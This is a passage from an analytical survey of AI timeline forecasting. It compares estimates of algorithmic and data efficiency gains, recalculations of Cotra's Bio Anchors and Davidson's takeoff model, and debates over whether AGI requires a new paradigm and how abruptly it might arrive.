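Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a similar experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public dataset. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Better data gave a 12x gain and better recipes gave a 3.7x gain.

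The data and recipe gains overlap, much as the ablations did. They multiply to 44x, but changing both improved efficiency by only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Changing the data first gives 12x, and the recipe then adds only a further 1.25x. Changing the recipe first gives 3.7x, and the data then adds a further 4x or so. Data matters more in either order, though how much more is very uncertain.

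Part of the gain from data comes from its resemblance to the test. In this experiment, training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers and legal opinions, gave much worse results than training on an older dataset of ordinary web pages, probably because the test questions are closer to web prose. Gundlach thinks much of the gap between GPT-2 and its replications comes from how OpenAI used its text, including training on it repeatedly. He attributes only about 2–4x to data quality when the amount of data is fixed, but finds data a more convincing explanation for gains on specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

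Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it more often. Their 12x figure is therefore a poor guide to the largest training runs. They also warn that 3.7x is not the full value of better recipes, because many changes to the model made large runs stable enough to finish.

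Better web data also cannot account for much of the trend that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain, because most of the models that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied had trained on the benchmarks' own text. Scale dependence explains that trend better. Data probably explains much more of the trend in scores on knowledge and reasoning tests, because developers can choose text that teaches what those tests require.

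### Progress without much more compute

In a February 2026 Epoch AI post, Ho accepts that both scale dependence and better data matter but doubts that either fully accounts for the numbers. He calls the extrapolation from the LSTM experiments heroic and notes that the strength of scale dependence might change with scale. He would like someone to repeat the experiments with more compute and to include data and post-training.

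Ho's strongest objection comes from recent models. Capability had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Some methods help more as compute grows, but that extra benefit cannot explain a rise in capability while compute stays level. Ho thinks better data probably explains the rise more fully, and he counts the environments in which models practise during reinforcement learning as data. Reasoning training itself is another possible explanation.

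Progress from data may depend on how much developers pay for it. Millidge reports that companies spend heavily on experts who write questions and worked answers, and on replicas of websites where models can practise. This led him to expect AGI later than he had before, because a system that needs so much preparation for each task seems to lack a general ability to learn. Patel and Han report a contrary argument from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error, so this work might speed up considerably once AI systems can do it.

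## 2025 to 2026: faster estimates and the forecast recalculated

Forecasters have to enter efficiency gains as a rate, whether the gains come from algorithms or data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a rate of about 3x a year for pre-training. From late 2025, other researchers published estimates between 3.5x and 60x a year. Over a decade, the lowest of these would cut the compute requirement by more than five orders of magnitude, and the highest by nearly eighteen. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things over different periods.

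### Catching up and moving the frontier

Aaron Scher, who wrote MIRI's post on the subject, separates catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after some model first reaches it. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models. Measuring frontier progress in compute requires knowing how much more compute an old method would have needed to reach a new level of capability, and usually nobody has trained a model with the old method using that much compute. Cotra's forecast needs the frontier rate because it concerns a capability that no model has reached.

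Distillation can make catch-up faster. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so the reduction looks like a large gain in efficiency. But frontier progress could also be faster than catch-up. If extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, as it did in chess, matching the gain from a better method would take a very large multiple of the compute.

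Scher measured catch-up on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of a dozen capability levels, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median efficiency gain across the levels was 16x a year between 2023 and 2025. An average weighted by his own judgement gave 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

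Estimates for individual levels ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year. The highest comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with much less compute. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week, so that figure partly reflects a difference between the two companies. Excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also used a great deal of compute, lowers the weighted average to 44x but does not change the median. Scher's own estimate, after considering other studies, is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

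His figures also include the arrival of reasoning models, which he scored at their highest setting, so the extra compute needed to run these models offsets part of the saving in training compute.

### Three more routes to a rate

The *Rosetta Stone* paper, by Ho and colleagues, estimates algorithmic progress at the frontier. They first estimated the slope k, the capability gained per unit of log compute, within families of models that share a training recipe. They then took the rise in the frontier score not explained by compute and attributed it to better methods. This rise was 0.297 points a year and the average slope was 0.168 (using natural logarithms), so the efficiency gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

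Only three model families, with twelve models in total, had enough data to estimate the slope. Using Llama 2 alone gives an estimate of 4x a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. A lower slope raises the estimate in two ways, because compute then explains less of the progress and each unexplained point corresponds to more compute.

Ho and colleagues tried two other methods. Comparing models of similar capability, much as Scher did, gave a median of 10x a year. A regression on compute and release date gave 20x, but compute rose steadily over time, so the regression cannot separate their effects well. The main estimate excludes distilled models, and including them gives about 5x. Distillation therefore does not seem to explain the high figures in this dataset. However, companies often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remained in the main sample.

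Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked from METR's time horizons. Because the horizon and compute had both grown at constant rates, they infer that the horizon Y is a power of effective compute:

Y ∝ (A × C)^γ

C is training compute and A is the efficiency multiplier. The estimate of γ from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families is about 0.45, so ten times the compute lengthens the horizon 2.8 times. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon grew about 3.3x a year, so effective compute must have grown about 14x a year. Training compute grew roughly 4x a year, which leaves 3.5x for efficiency.

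The same formula gives a much higher figure for the period after the first reasoning models. With the horizon doubling every four months, effective compute would have to grow almost 100x a year. If training compute still grew about fourfold a year, efficiency must have improved about 25x a year, which falls within Scher's range. So the gap between 3.5x and 16x or more may be due as much to the period as to the method. But γ comes from models without reasoning training, and A in this formula includes everything that longer answers contributed.

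In a February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess was that training efficiency, including post-training, improves 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He added that his numbers might change from day to day. He also found 10x hard to reconcile with the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are not very different even though the models were released almost six years apart. At 10x a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in that time.

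| Estimate | What it tracks | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5–64x (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's time horizon, 2019–2025 | 3.5x | 2–37x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, slopes within families | Capability score from 2023 | 6x | 1–50x |
| The same paper, models of similar capability | Capability score from 2023 | 10x | 2–400x |
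| The same paper, regression | Capability score from 2023 | 20x | 7–40x (95%) |
| MIRI, median level | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x | 2–30,000x across levels |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57x | 2–30,000x across levels |
| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI | All training compute | 10x | 2–50x (80%) |

Ho's interval corresponds to a halving time of between two months and a year. Even a year is shorter than the two to three years Cotra assumed.

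### How much compute explains at the frontier

A fast catch-up rate does not mean that better methods produced the leading models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and fitted this formula:

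ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and C is training compute. The term δ represents progress that all developers share in a given period, ν a developer's lasting advantage, and ε what is specific to one model. Dividing any of these terms by β converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. Between the first and last periods, δ is 0.692 and β is 0.789, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5x a year.

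Over the same period, the compute behind the highest-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The table divides the rise in score between the two, in the units on the left side of the formula.

| Source of the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| The developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
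| Particular to the model | −1.3 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 |

Compute alone more than accounts for the rise. Mertens and colleagues conclude that 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes from compute, and that progress there could slow considerably if compute stops growing so fast.

The results are very different at a fixed, low score. The compute needed to reach 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. The 50-fold fall ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result on that model's outputs. Reductions in compute from distillation, including this one, do not carry over to a capability that nobody has reached.

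The finding about the frontier also has weaknesses. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, and an overestimate would inflate the contribution from compute and produce a negative model effect like the −1.3 in the table. Compute remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues dropped the estimates from that source. Their sample excludes reasoning models, the largest change of method in the period, because they lacked data on compute per answer. It also ends before GPT-5, which scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index with less training compute.

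The results also don't support a steady rate of shared progress. The estimate for the middle period is 0.702, slightly above the 0.692 for the last, so the whole gain appears between the first two periods. The size of the total gain depends heavily on the sample. The coefficients imply a gain of 2.2x when the sample is limited to the major developers, but 51x when it is limited further to the half of their models with the most compute. Larger gains at larger scale would fit the idea of scale-dependent innovation, but each half contains only 61 models.

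### Twelve orders of magnitude

In a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used the newer figures to grade the Bio Anchors forecast. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared the forecast's inputs with data from Epoch AI. According to Alexander, Cotra expected efficiency to improve 1.3x a year, but it improved 3.0x. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Dividing effective compute growth by efficiency growth gives the growth in physical compute, which was 3.6x a year compared with the roughly 2.8x she expected.

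Alexander estimates that the models of 2020 were about twelve orders of magnitude short of the target. At a constant yearly growth factor r, closing that gap takes 12/log₁₀ r years.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates as forecast | 3.6x | 22 | 2042 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7x | 18 | 2038 |
| Efficiency corrected | 8.3x | 13 | 2033 |
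| Both corrected | 10.7x | 12 | 2032 |
| Both corrected, with efficiency at Ho's 10x | 36x | 8 | 2028 |

The efficiency estimate accounts for about three-quarters of the error in the growth rate, on a logarithmic scale. This supports Alexander's remark that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought the forecast very close to current views.

However, the remark omits Cotra's cap on efficiency gains. She assumed that better algorithms could reduce the requirement by at most a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor, which she weighted most heavily. At 3x a year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years, and physical compute would have to supply the other nine orders of magnitude. At the 2.8x a year she expected for compute, the whole distance would still take about 20 years. Correcting the rate but keeping the cap therefore saves little more than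 a year. The 12-year figure requires efficiency to improve about 370,000-fold, so Cotra misjudged both how fast algorithms would improve and how far they could.

The date in the first row is also ten years earlier than Cotra's median of 2052. She expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, and her assumptions for the later period imply that effective compute grows only about 2.4x to 2.6x a year. Crox's review gives 2.5x as the rate in the 2023 model that extended hers. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, until 2050, which is much closer to her median.

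Nobody can yet check whether the 2052 forecast is right. Alexander judges it too late because current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but many of those forecasts rely on the same kind of trend. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. There is strong evidence that she underestimated the growth of effective compute, but the case for AGI arriving well before 2052 still depends on the estimate of how much compute it requires being roughly right.

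### What Crox's review changed

Crox recalculated the 2023 model, which Tom Davidson had built on Bio Anchors by adding AI systems that help with research. According to Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch AI's numbers moved the model's date for AGI to 2030. Crox's own steps show that those numbers account for only part of the change. He was forecasting when an AI could do essentially all economic tasks.

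| Version of Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and efficiency | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

His overall estimate of 2030 averages several scenarios, and most of them assume that growth will slow before long.

The lower requirement matters as much as the faster growth. Davidson had assumed that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute, and had estimated that this was six orders of magnitude more than automating 1% of tasks would take. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That left a gap of a little over five orders of magnitude, which lowered the requirement to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, or 1/5,000 of Davidson's figure.

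Yudkowsky had expected this quantity to be too high, so Crox's review gives his argument more support than Alexander's summary suggests. The support is weak, though, because nobody has measured what share of AI research those systems could automate. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible and called the evidence suggestive. At 1%, the requirement would be 10³³. The change also assumes that Davidson was right about the distance of six orders of magnitude, since it moves only the starting point.

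### A misjudged rate or a change of method

Alexander concludes that the forecast was too late because it used a wrong rate, and that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected has not happened. He had understood Yudkowsky to mean that the date could be early either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better. On this reading, the first happened, so Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was too late but not about the new paradigm. Alexander mentions the change in time horizons around 2024, but thinks it was too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude and affected something Cotra was not measuring.

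He says Cotra's rate was wrong because it came from an easy task, matching AlexNet, and harder tasks leave more room for improvement. Hernandez and Brown's data give little support for this, because the harder of their two image targets had almost the same halving time, 17 months instead of 16. The choice of field mattered more, since they found much faster progress in translation. Cotra also lowered the rate from the 1.7x a year implied by the AlexNet figure to 1.3x, which accounts for nearly a third of the gap between her rate and 3x on a logarithmic scale.

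The 3x estimate comes from models published between 2012 and 2023, so it includes the gain from the Transformer. Removing the gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for the Transformer lowers the rate from 3.0x to about 2.4x a year. Twelve orders of magnitude would then take 13 years instead of 12, a difference too small to undermine Alexander's reading.

Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. They found that the improvements that work equally well at any scale amount to only 2.6x in total. Cotra's rate of 1.3x a year, which she meant to cover steady refinement, would have given more than 10x over nine years. If they are right, her rate was too high for steady refinement, and the measured trend exceeded it because of changes like the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which she had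 left out.

A missed change of method explains at most part of the error, though, because Cotra's starting point, the methods of 2020, already included the Transformer. The 3x rate also comes largely from models older than her forecast, so it is better evidence of what she should have inferred from the past than of how algorithms improved after she wrote.

Estimates from 2023 onwards cover the years after the forecast, and a jump could explain much of the progress they measure. Suppose efficiency kept improving at 3x a year and reasoning training added a single tenfold gain, as Ho and Berg estimated. The total over two years would be 90x, or about 9.5x a year, which is very close to Ho's central guess. The match is partly luck, and faster progress of other kinds could produce the same figure. But the two explanations lead to very different forecasts, because ten years at 10x a year would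 multiply efficiency by ten billion, while ten years at 3x with no further jump would multiply it by about 59,000. A forecaster who uses 10x in the formula because of one jump is assuming that a similar jump will happen every two years.

The record up to 2026 only partly supports either side. Effective compute remained a workable measure, which Yudkowsky had doubted, but Cotra's estimate erred in the direction Yudkowsky expected. The corrected rate matches later events only if it includes changes of method.

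### Research done by AI

Cotra's forecast and the corrected version both assume that efficiency improves with time, while Davidson's model makes it depend on research. In his model, people, money and AI systems all contribute to better hardware and software, and AI's share of that contribution grows as effective compute rises. Better AI therefore speeds up the research that produces the next improvement. Adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten.

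How fast this happens depends on the gap between partial and full automation. Davidson's central estimate is that going from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, reports that he expected this transition to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. In Crox's updated central scenario, algorithms become more than a million times as efficient in the two years around full automation. These enormous changes follow from smooth equations and need no new paradigm.

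Whether the feedback sustains itself depends on the returns to research. If doubling all the research effort ever spent multiplies efficiency by 2^r, progress can keep accelerating when r is above 1 and AI does the research. Ho notes in the Epoch AI post that published estimates of r range from below 1 to above it, and that many assume efficiency grew 3x a year. If it grew 10x a year with the same research effort, r would roughly double. But if much of the measured gain came from using the Transformer at ever larger scale, researchers contributed less than it seems, and r should be lower. Ho knew of no model that counted growth in training compute as a source of software progress. He now thought runaway software improvement less likely than before, but still possible.

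Whitfill and colleagues take the opposite approach to Davidson and assume that research depends only on the compute available for experiments, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The constant β measures how much harder further improvements become as efficiency rises, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Eventually, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as E on a logarithmic scale. Halving compute growth then halves the growth of METR's time horizon. Under OpenAI's projections of its spending, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The assumption rules out a runaway driven by AI researchers, because adding more of them would not relieve the shortage of compute. When Whitfill and colleagues add human staff to the formula, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

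*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, places Davidson's model and *GATE* in the same line of work as Bio Anchors. Both models set their training requirement the way Bio Anchors does, then add the automation of AI research. The AI Futures forecasters also measure progress by the length of tasks AI can do. Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that they guessed AI would need a task horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own improvement. That threshold could be easier to check than a FLOP estimate based on biology, although Alexander adds that it may not correspond to the same length on METR's graph.

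### Where a jump could enter

None of these equations produces a change of method by itself, but a modeller who learns of a new method can often add it by hand. Where the modeller adds it depends on what the method does.

| What the new method does | Where a modeller can enter it | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the same factor at every scale | A higher A, or a lower requirement | When the next such saving will come |
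| Gains more from each increase in compute | Faster growth of effective compute | The dependence on budgets continuing to grow |
| Uses more compute per answer | A longer time horizon, or a larger share of tasks automated | The cost of running the model |
| Does what no amount of compute could do before | A separate probability that old methods fail | Any ratio between old and new compute |

Davidson's report discusses trading training compute for inference compute, so his model, like *GATE*, can represent reasoning models better than Bio Anchors could. For steeper slopes, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the substitution in the second row. It gives algorithms and data a single growth rate. It also treats a change in the scaling exponent as equivalent to multiplying another growth rate by a constant, which works only while compute keeps growing steadily.

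In the formula of Whitfill and colleagues, the lead from a sudden efficiency gain can shrink quickly. Suppose β is 1 and efficiency would normally grow 3.5x a year. A tenfold gain puts developers ten times ahead of the old path at first, but only 3.6 times ahead after one year and 1.7 times after two. The lead shrinks because the discovery adds a fixed amount to A, while continued experiments add larger and larger amounts. This makes sense if researchers would soon have found something equivalent anyway. It makes much less sense for a method that leads to a new series of improvements, as the Transformer did, and a modeller would then have to change β or λ as well.

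## 2025 to 2026: forecasting the next paradigm shift

A modeller can add a new method to these equations once she knows what it does. If she thinks AGI requires a method nobody has found yet, she has to estimate when someone will find it and how it will affect the trend. Researchers who expect such a change disagree about whether it means current forecasts put AGI too early or too late.

### Sceptics of language models

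Scott Alexander describes two well-known sceptics in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. If either is right, a forecast based on effective compute could give too early a date.

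Some people conclude that AGI is very far off. A commenter on *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* thought a new paradigm could take centuries to arrive, and that if it did, people working on AI safety could declare success and stop.

Steven Byrnes also doubts that language models will become AGI, but he finds the alternative more alarming. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that AGI will come from a learning algorithm like the brain's. He cites the human cortex as evidence that a suitable algorithm exists. He considers the cortex a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. Its design is simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it allowed people to invent farming, science and computers. Nobody knows how it works, and Byrnes says simulations based on current theories of the cortex are toy models with no practical use, so there is no trend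 in their performance to extrapolate.

Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics processor could train a brain-like system to human level, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth of that would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a human brain would perform that much computation in less than eight months. Byrnes must therefore think that the brain computes much less than Cotra assumed, or that a machine could learn much faster than a person does. He bases his guess on his own views about what the brain computes and does not defend it in the post.

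Cotra excluded requirements as low as 2 × 10²² FLOP because somebody would probably have met them already. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook highly profitable inventions for years, but he gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also points out that a simple solution can still take a long time to find.

He estimates that the new paradigm is "probably" 5 to 25 years away, which from mid-2025 means between 2030 and 2050. If he is right, people who expect language models to become AGI within a few years are predicting AGI too early and greatly overestimating the compute it requires.

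Byrnes also expects an abrupt change. Once the new method does anything that looks like progress towards AGI, he thinks 0 to 30 person-years of research could take it to superintelligence, within two years at most. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes argues that language models become useful early because they imitate human text, but that this imitation also makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. It would look unimpressive for most of its development, and he thinks whatever got it to human level would take it further with little extra work.

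Reasoning models have not changed his mind. In the discussion of his post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he says that people can do a kind of "figuring things out" that language models cannot, "not now and not ever". He argues in the post that even if reinforcement learning used half the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model learns. He accepts that this small amount makes models much better at the tasks companies care about.

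One of Byrnes's examples shows how a small change could have a large effect. Suppose a problem requires 20 correct steps in a row, and a pre-trained model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 95% per step, it solves the problem in 36% of attempts. Byrnes concludes that such a gain need not involve a new way of solving problems. But the example also shows why his claim about language models is hard to test. A model that lacks an ability and one that only needs to be more reliable at each step would both fail every time in any feasible number of attempts. Byrnes also finds it difficult to turn his claim into specific predictions.

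### A candidate with published results

Researchers have published experiments on a smaller change, called latent reasoning. COCONUT (Chain of Continuous Thought) takes a model's last hidden state, the internal numbers the model would use to choose its next word, and feeds it directly back in as the next input instead of having the model write out its reasoning. The COCONUT abstract, quoted in *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, describes the method as a new paradigm and reports that it improved a language model's reasoning in experiments.

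A commenter on *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* on LessWrong wrote that latent reasoning is a fairly obvious idea, but that nobody seemed to have got convincing results from it. Another reader had reported that the COCONUT results did not replicate. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post nonetheless expects developers to move towards hidden reasoning by 2030 to 2032, as they run short of text for pre-training and rely more on reinforcement learning.

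COCONUT modifies an existing language model, so if it worked well at scale, its arrival would probably resemble that of reasoning models. It would be a paradigm shift only in a loose sense, and it would not settle whether AGI needs the larger change that LeCun, Marcus and Byrnes expect.

### Alexander's waiting-time rule

Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models cannot become AGI, and asks how different their replacement would have to be. The brain is a neural network, so he thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. He concludes that the missing advance may be about as large as the Transformer, or at most as large as deep learning.

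To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last comparable advance came a years ago, the chance that the next one comes within t years is

P = t / (a + t)

This follows if today is equally likely to be any moment in the gap between the two advances. The next advance comes within t years exactly when at least a/(a + t) of the gap has already passed, and the chance of that is 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t).

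The table applies the rule to dates from Alexander's own list of landmarks, counting from 2026.

| Advance to match | Age | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
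| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs another advance as large as the Transformer or deep learning should give a 25% chance that it arrives within three to five years, which is about when people who think language models will be enough expect AGI.

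This is a good argument against inferring that AGI must be generations away. The rule gives only an 8% chance that the next advance as large as the Transformer is more than a century away. But it also gives a 25% chance that the advance is more than 27 years away, and the distribution's long tail makes the average wait infinite. The rule therefore supports taking an early date seriously, but it doesn't make a late one unlikely.

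The result depends heavily on which past advances count as comparable. Ho and his co-authors estimated that reasoning training and the Transformer each brought gains of about tenfold. By those estimates, the last advance as large as the Transformer came in 2024, and the chance of another within three years is 60% rather than 25%. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a much larger gain for the Transformer, 352-fold, and by that estimate reasoning training would be too small to count.

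A forecaster can make the estimate less sensitive to a single date by using two past advances, deep learning and the Transformer. If comparable advances arrive at a constant rate about which she initially knows nothing, the chance of waiting longer than t years is (16/(16 + t))². The median wait falls from 9 years to 6.6, and the wait with a 25% chance of being exceeded falls from 27 years to 16. Two advances are still very little data, and Alexander chose his landmarks knowing which ones had led to language models.

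If discoveries become harder to make, he expects growth in the number of researchers to make up for it, as he thinks it usually has in other fields. He also expects AI systems that do research to speed up discovery further. He therefore treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait.

But he also says that leading companies will not risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. If so, the best-funded researchers have not been looking for the Transformer's successor, and the nine years since the Transformer are weak evidence of how hard it is to find. The successor could therefore come earlier or later than the rule implies.

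### From discovery to use

A new method may also take years to become useful. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander attributes most of that to scaling up, and the large computers now exist. Byrnes also expects the next paradigm to avoid some of the delays that slowed language models, such as building data centres and training a large pool of specialists. But he expects it to have trouble attracting money and attention until it can do something that language models cannot. If it takes two years to turn a discovery into AGI, the 25% date for an advance as large as the Transformer moves from three years away to five.

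Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would probably not change the long-run trend. He thinks earlier paradigms let scaling continue after older methods stopped turning compute into results efficiently. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try existing proposals. Progress would then resume from where it stopped, at the same rate.

The arrival of reasoning models is evidence against the last part of this claim. On Epoch AI's capability index, reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast as other models. If the next change is similar, a forecaster who assumes the old rate will predict that capabilities arrive later than they do. But non-reasoning models were still improving when reasoning models arrived, so this case does not show how companies would cope if their main method stopped working.

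His own list gives less reason to expect a quick recovery, because it includes nothing between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Researchers had far less compute then, so the delay may be due more to hardware than to the time it takes to find good ideas. A recovery within months still requires one of the available proposals to work, and the latent reasoning results do not yet give much confidence that one does.

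### Gradual arrivals and sudden ones

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the transition would be more gradual. He expects researchers to build a weak version of the new method first, and perhaps combine it with language models, so its early gains will be part of the existing trend. He thinks someone will train a system that automates much of AI research, using a much larger cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a graphics processor.

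He doubts that a simple central idea means quick development. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, he says, but researchers took years to reach today's systems. Chess and Go programs also took many years to improve from weak human play to the level of the best players.

Greenblatt uses training results from Go programs in the AlphaZero family to estimate how fast ability rises with compute. He finds that ten times the compute raised playing strength by roughly two to four standard deviations of human ability. Going from a skilled player to far beyond the best one would therefore take perhaps 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI systems that match top human experts, he expects a smaller gain, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, getting three standard deviations past the best person would take about 300 times the compute.

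How much this slows progress depends on how much compute the first human-level system needs. If a single graphics processor can train one, as Byrnes believes, 300 times as much compute is easy to get and progress could still be very fast. If training the first one already takes one of the largest clusters, building 300 times as much compute could take years. Greenblatt expects early versions to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. The two men therefore disagree most about how quickly researchers would remove that inefficiency.

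Byrnes thinks researchers would quickly get a new method close to its best efficiency. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he treats his low estimate of progress in the core training algorithm of language models since 2018 as some evidence that this usually happens. On this view, a new method would have little slow improvement ahead of it, so slow progress within a paradigm is evidence for a sudden change between paradigms. Byrnes does not consider the analogy with language models strong, and the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured in image classifiers suggests that improvements can also accumulate for years.

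Whether a new method produces a jump also depends on when developers adopt it. The earlier hypothetical method with a steeper scaling slope overtakes the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP. If developers switch at that point, progress speeds up but does not jump, whereas if they wait until budgets reach 10²⁵ FLOP, they get a tenfold efficiency gain all at once. A poor early version can cause this delay, because developers have little reason to invest in a method that performs worse than the one they have.

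One LessWrong contributor gave about a 10% chance that a breakthrough takes AI from a much lower level to very powerful within roughly a month. The contributor gave about a 40% chance that very powerful AI arrives while a method invented in the previous year is substantially speeding up progress. If these cases don't overlap, the estimates imply about a 50% chance that neither happens.

The contributor argued that most advances are gradual. One example was reasoning models, which OpenAI had prototyped by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview. Outsiders still saw a jump of several points on Epoch AI's index. Forecasters who use public data can therefore see a sudden change even when progress inside a company was gradual. The contributor gave the 10% and 40% as personal estimates and was especially unsure of the 40%.

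### A worked example

To see how these disagreements affect a predicted date, suppose that AGI is eight orders of magnitude of effective compute away and that steady progress covers one of them each year. Suppose also that paradigm shifts arrive at random, once every nine years on average, and that each adds two more orders of magnitude of progress. A forecaster who leaves out the shifts would predict AGI in eight years.

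If today's method is sufficient for AGI, a paradigm shift can only make it arrive sooner. The chance of at least one shift in the first six years is 49% (1 − e^(−6/9)), and in that case AGI arrives in six years or less. If no shift occurs within eight years, which has a 41% chance, her forecast of eight years is exactly right. On average, AGI arrives in 6.7 years. She could correct most of her error by adding the average contribution of shifts to her rate of progress, which would raise it to 1.22 orders of magnitude a year and shorten her forecast to 6.5 years.

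If today's method can never reach AGI but the next paradigm shift is enough by itself, the date of AGI depends only on when that shift arrives. The median wait is 6.2 years, but there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 20.7 years.

Another possibility, based on Alexander's idea, is that the next shift adds no gain of its own but lets progress resume at the old rate. Suppose today's method stalls after five years. If the shift has arrived by then, progress continues without delay. Otherwise, progress stops until the shift arrives.

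| Assumption | Chance within 6 years | Chance within 8 years | Median | 10% chance of taking longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's method is sufficient | 49% | 100% | 6.2 years | Never takes longer than 8 years |
| A shift is required and is enough by itself | 49% | 59% | 6.2 years | 20.7 years |
| Today's method stalls after 5 years and a shift restores the old rate | 0% | 43% | 9.2 years | 23.7 years |

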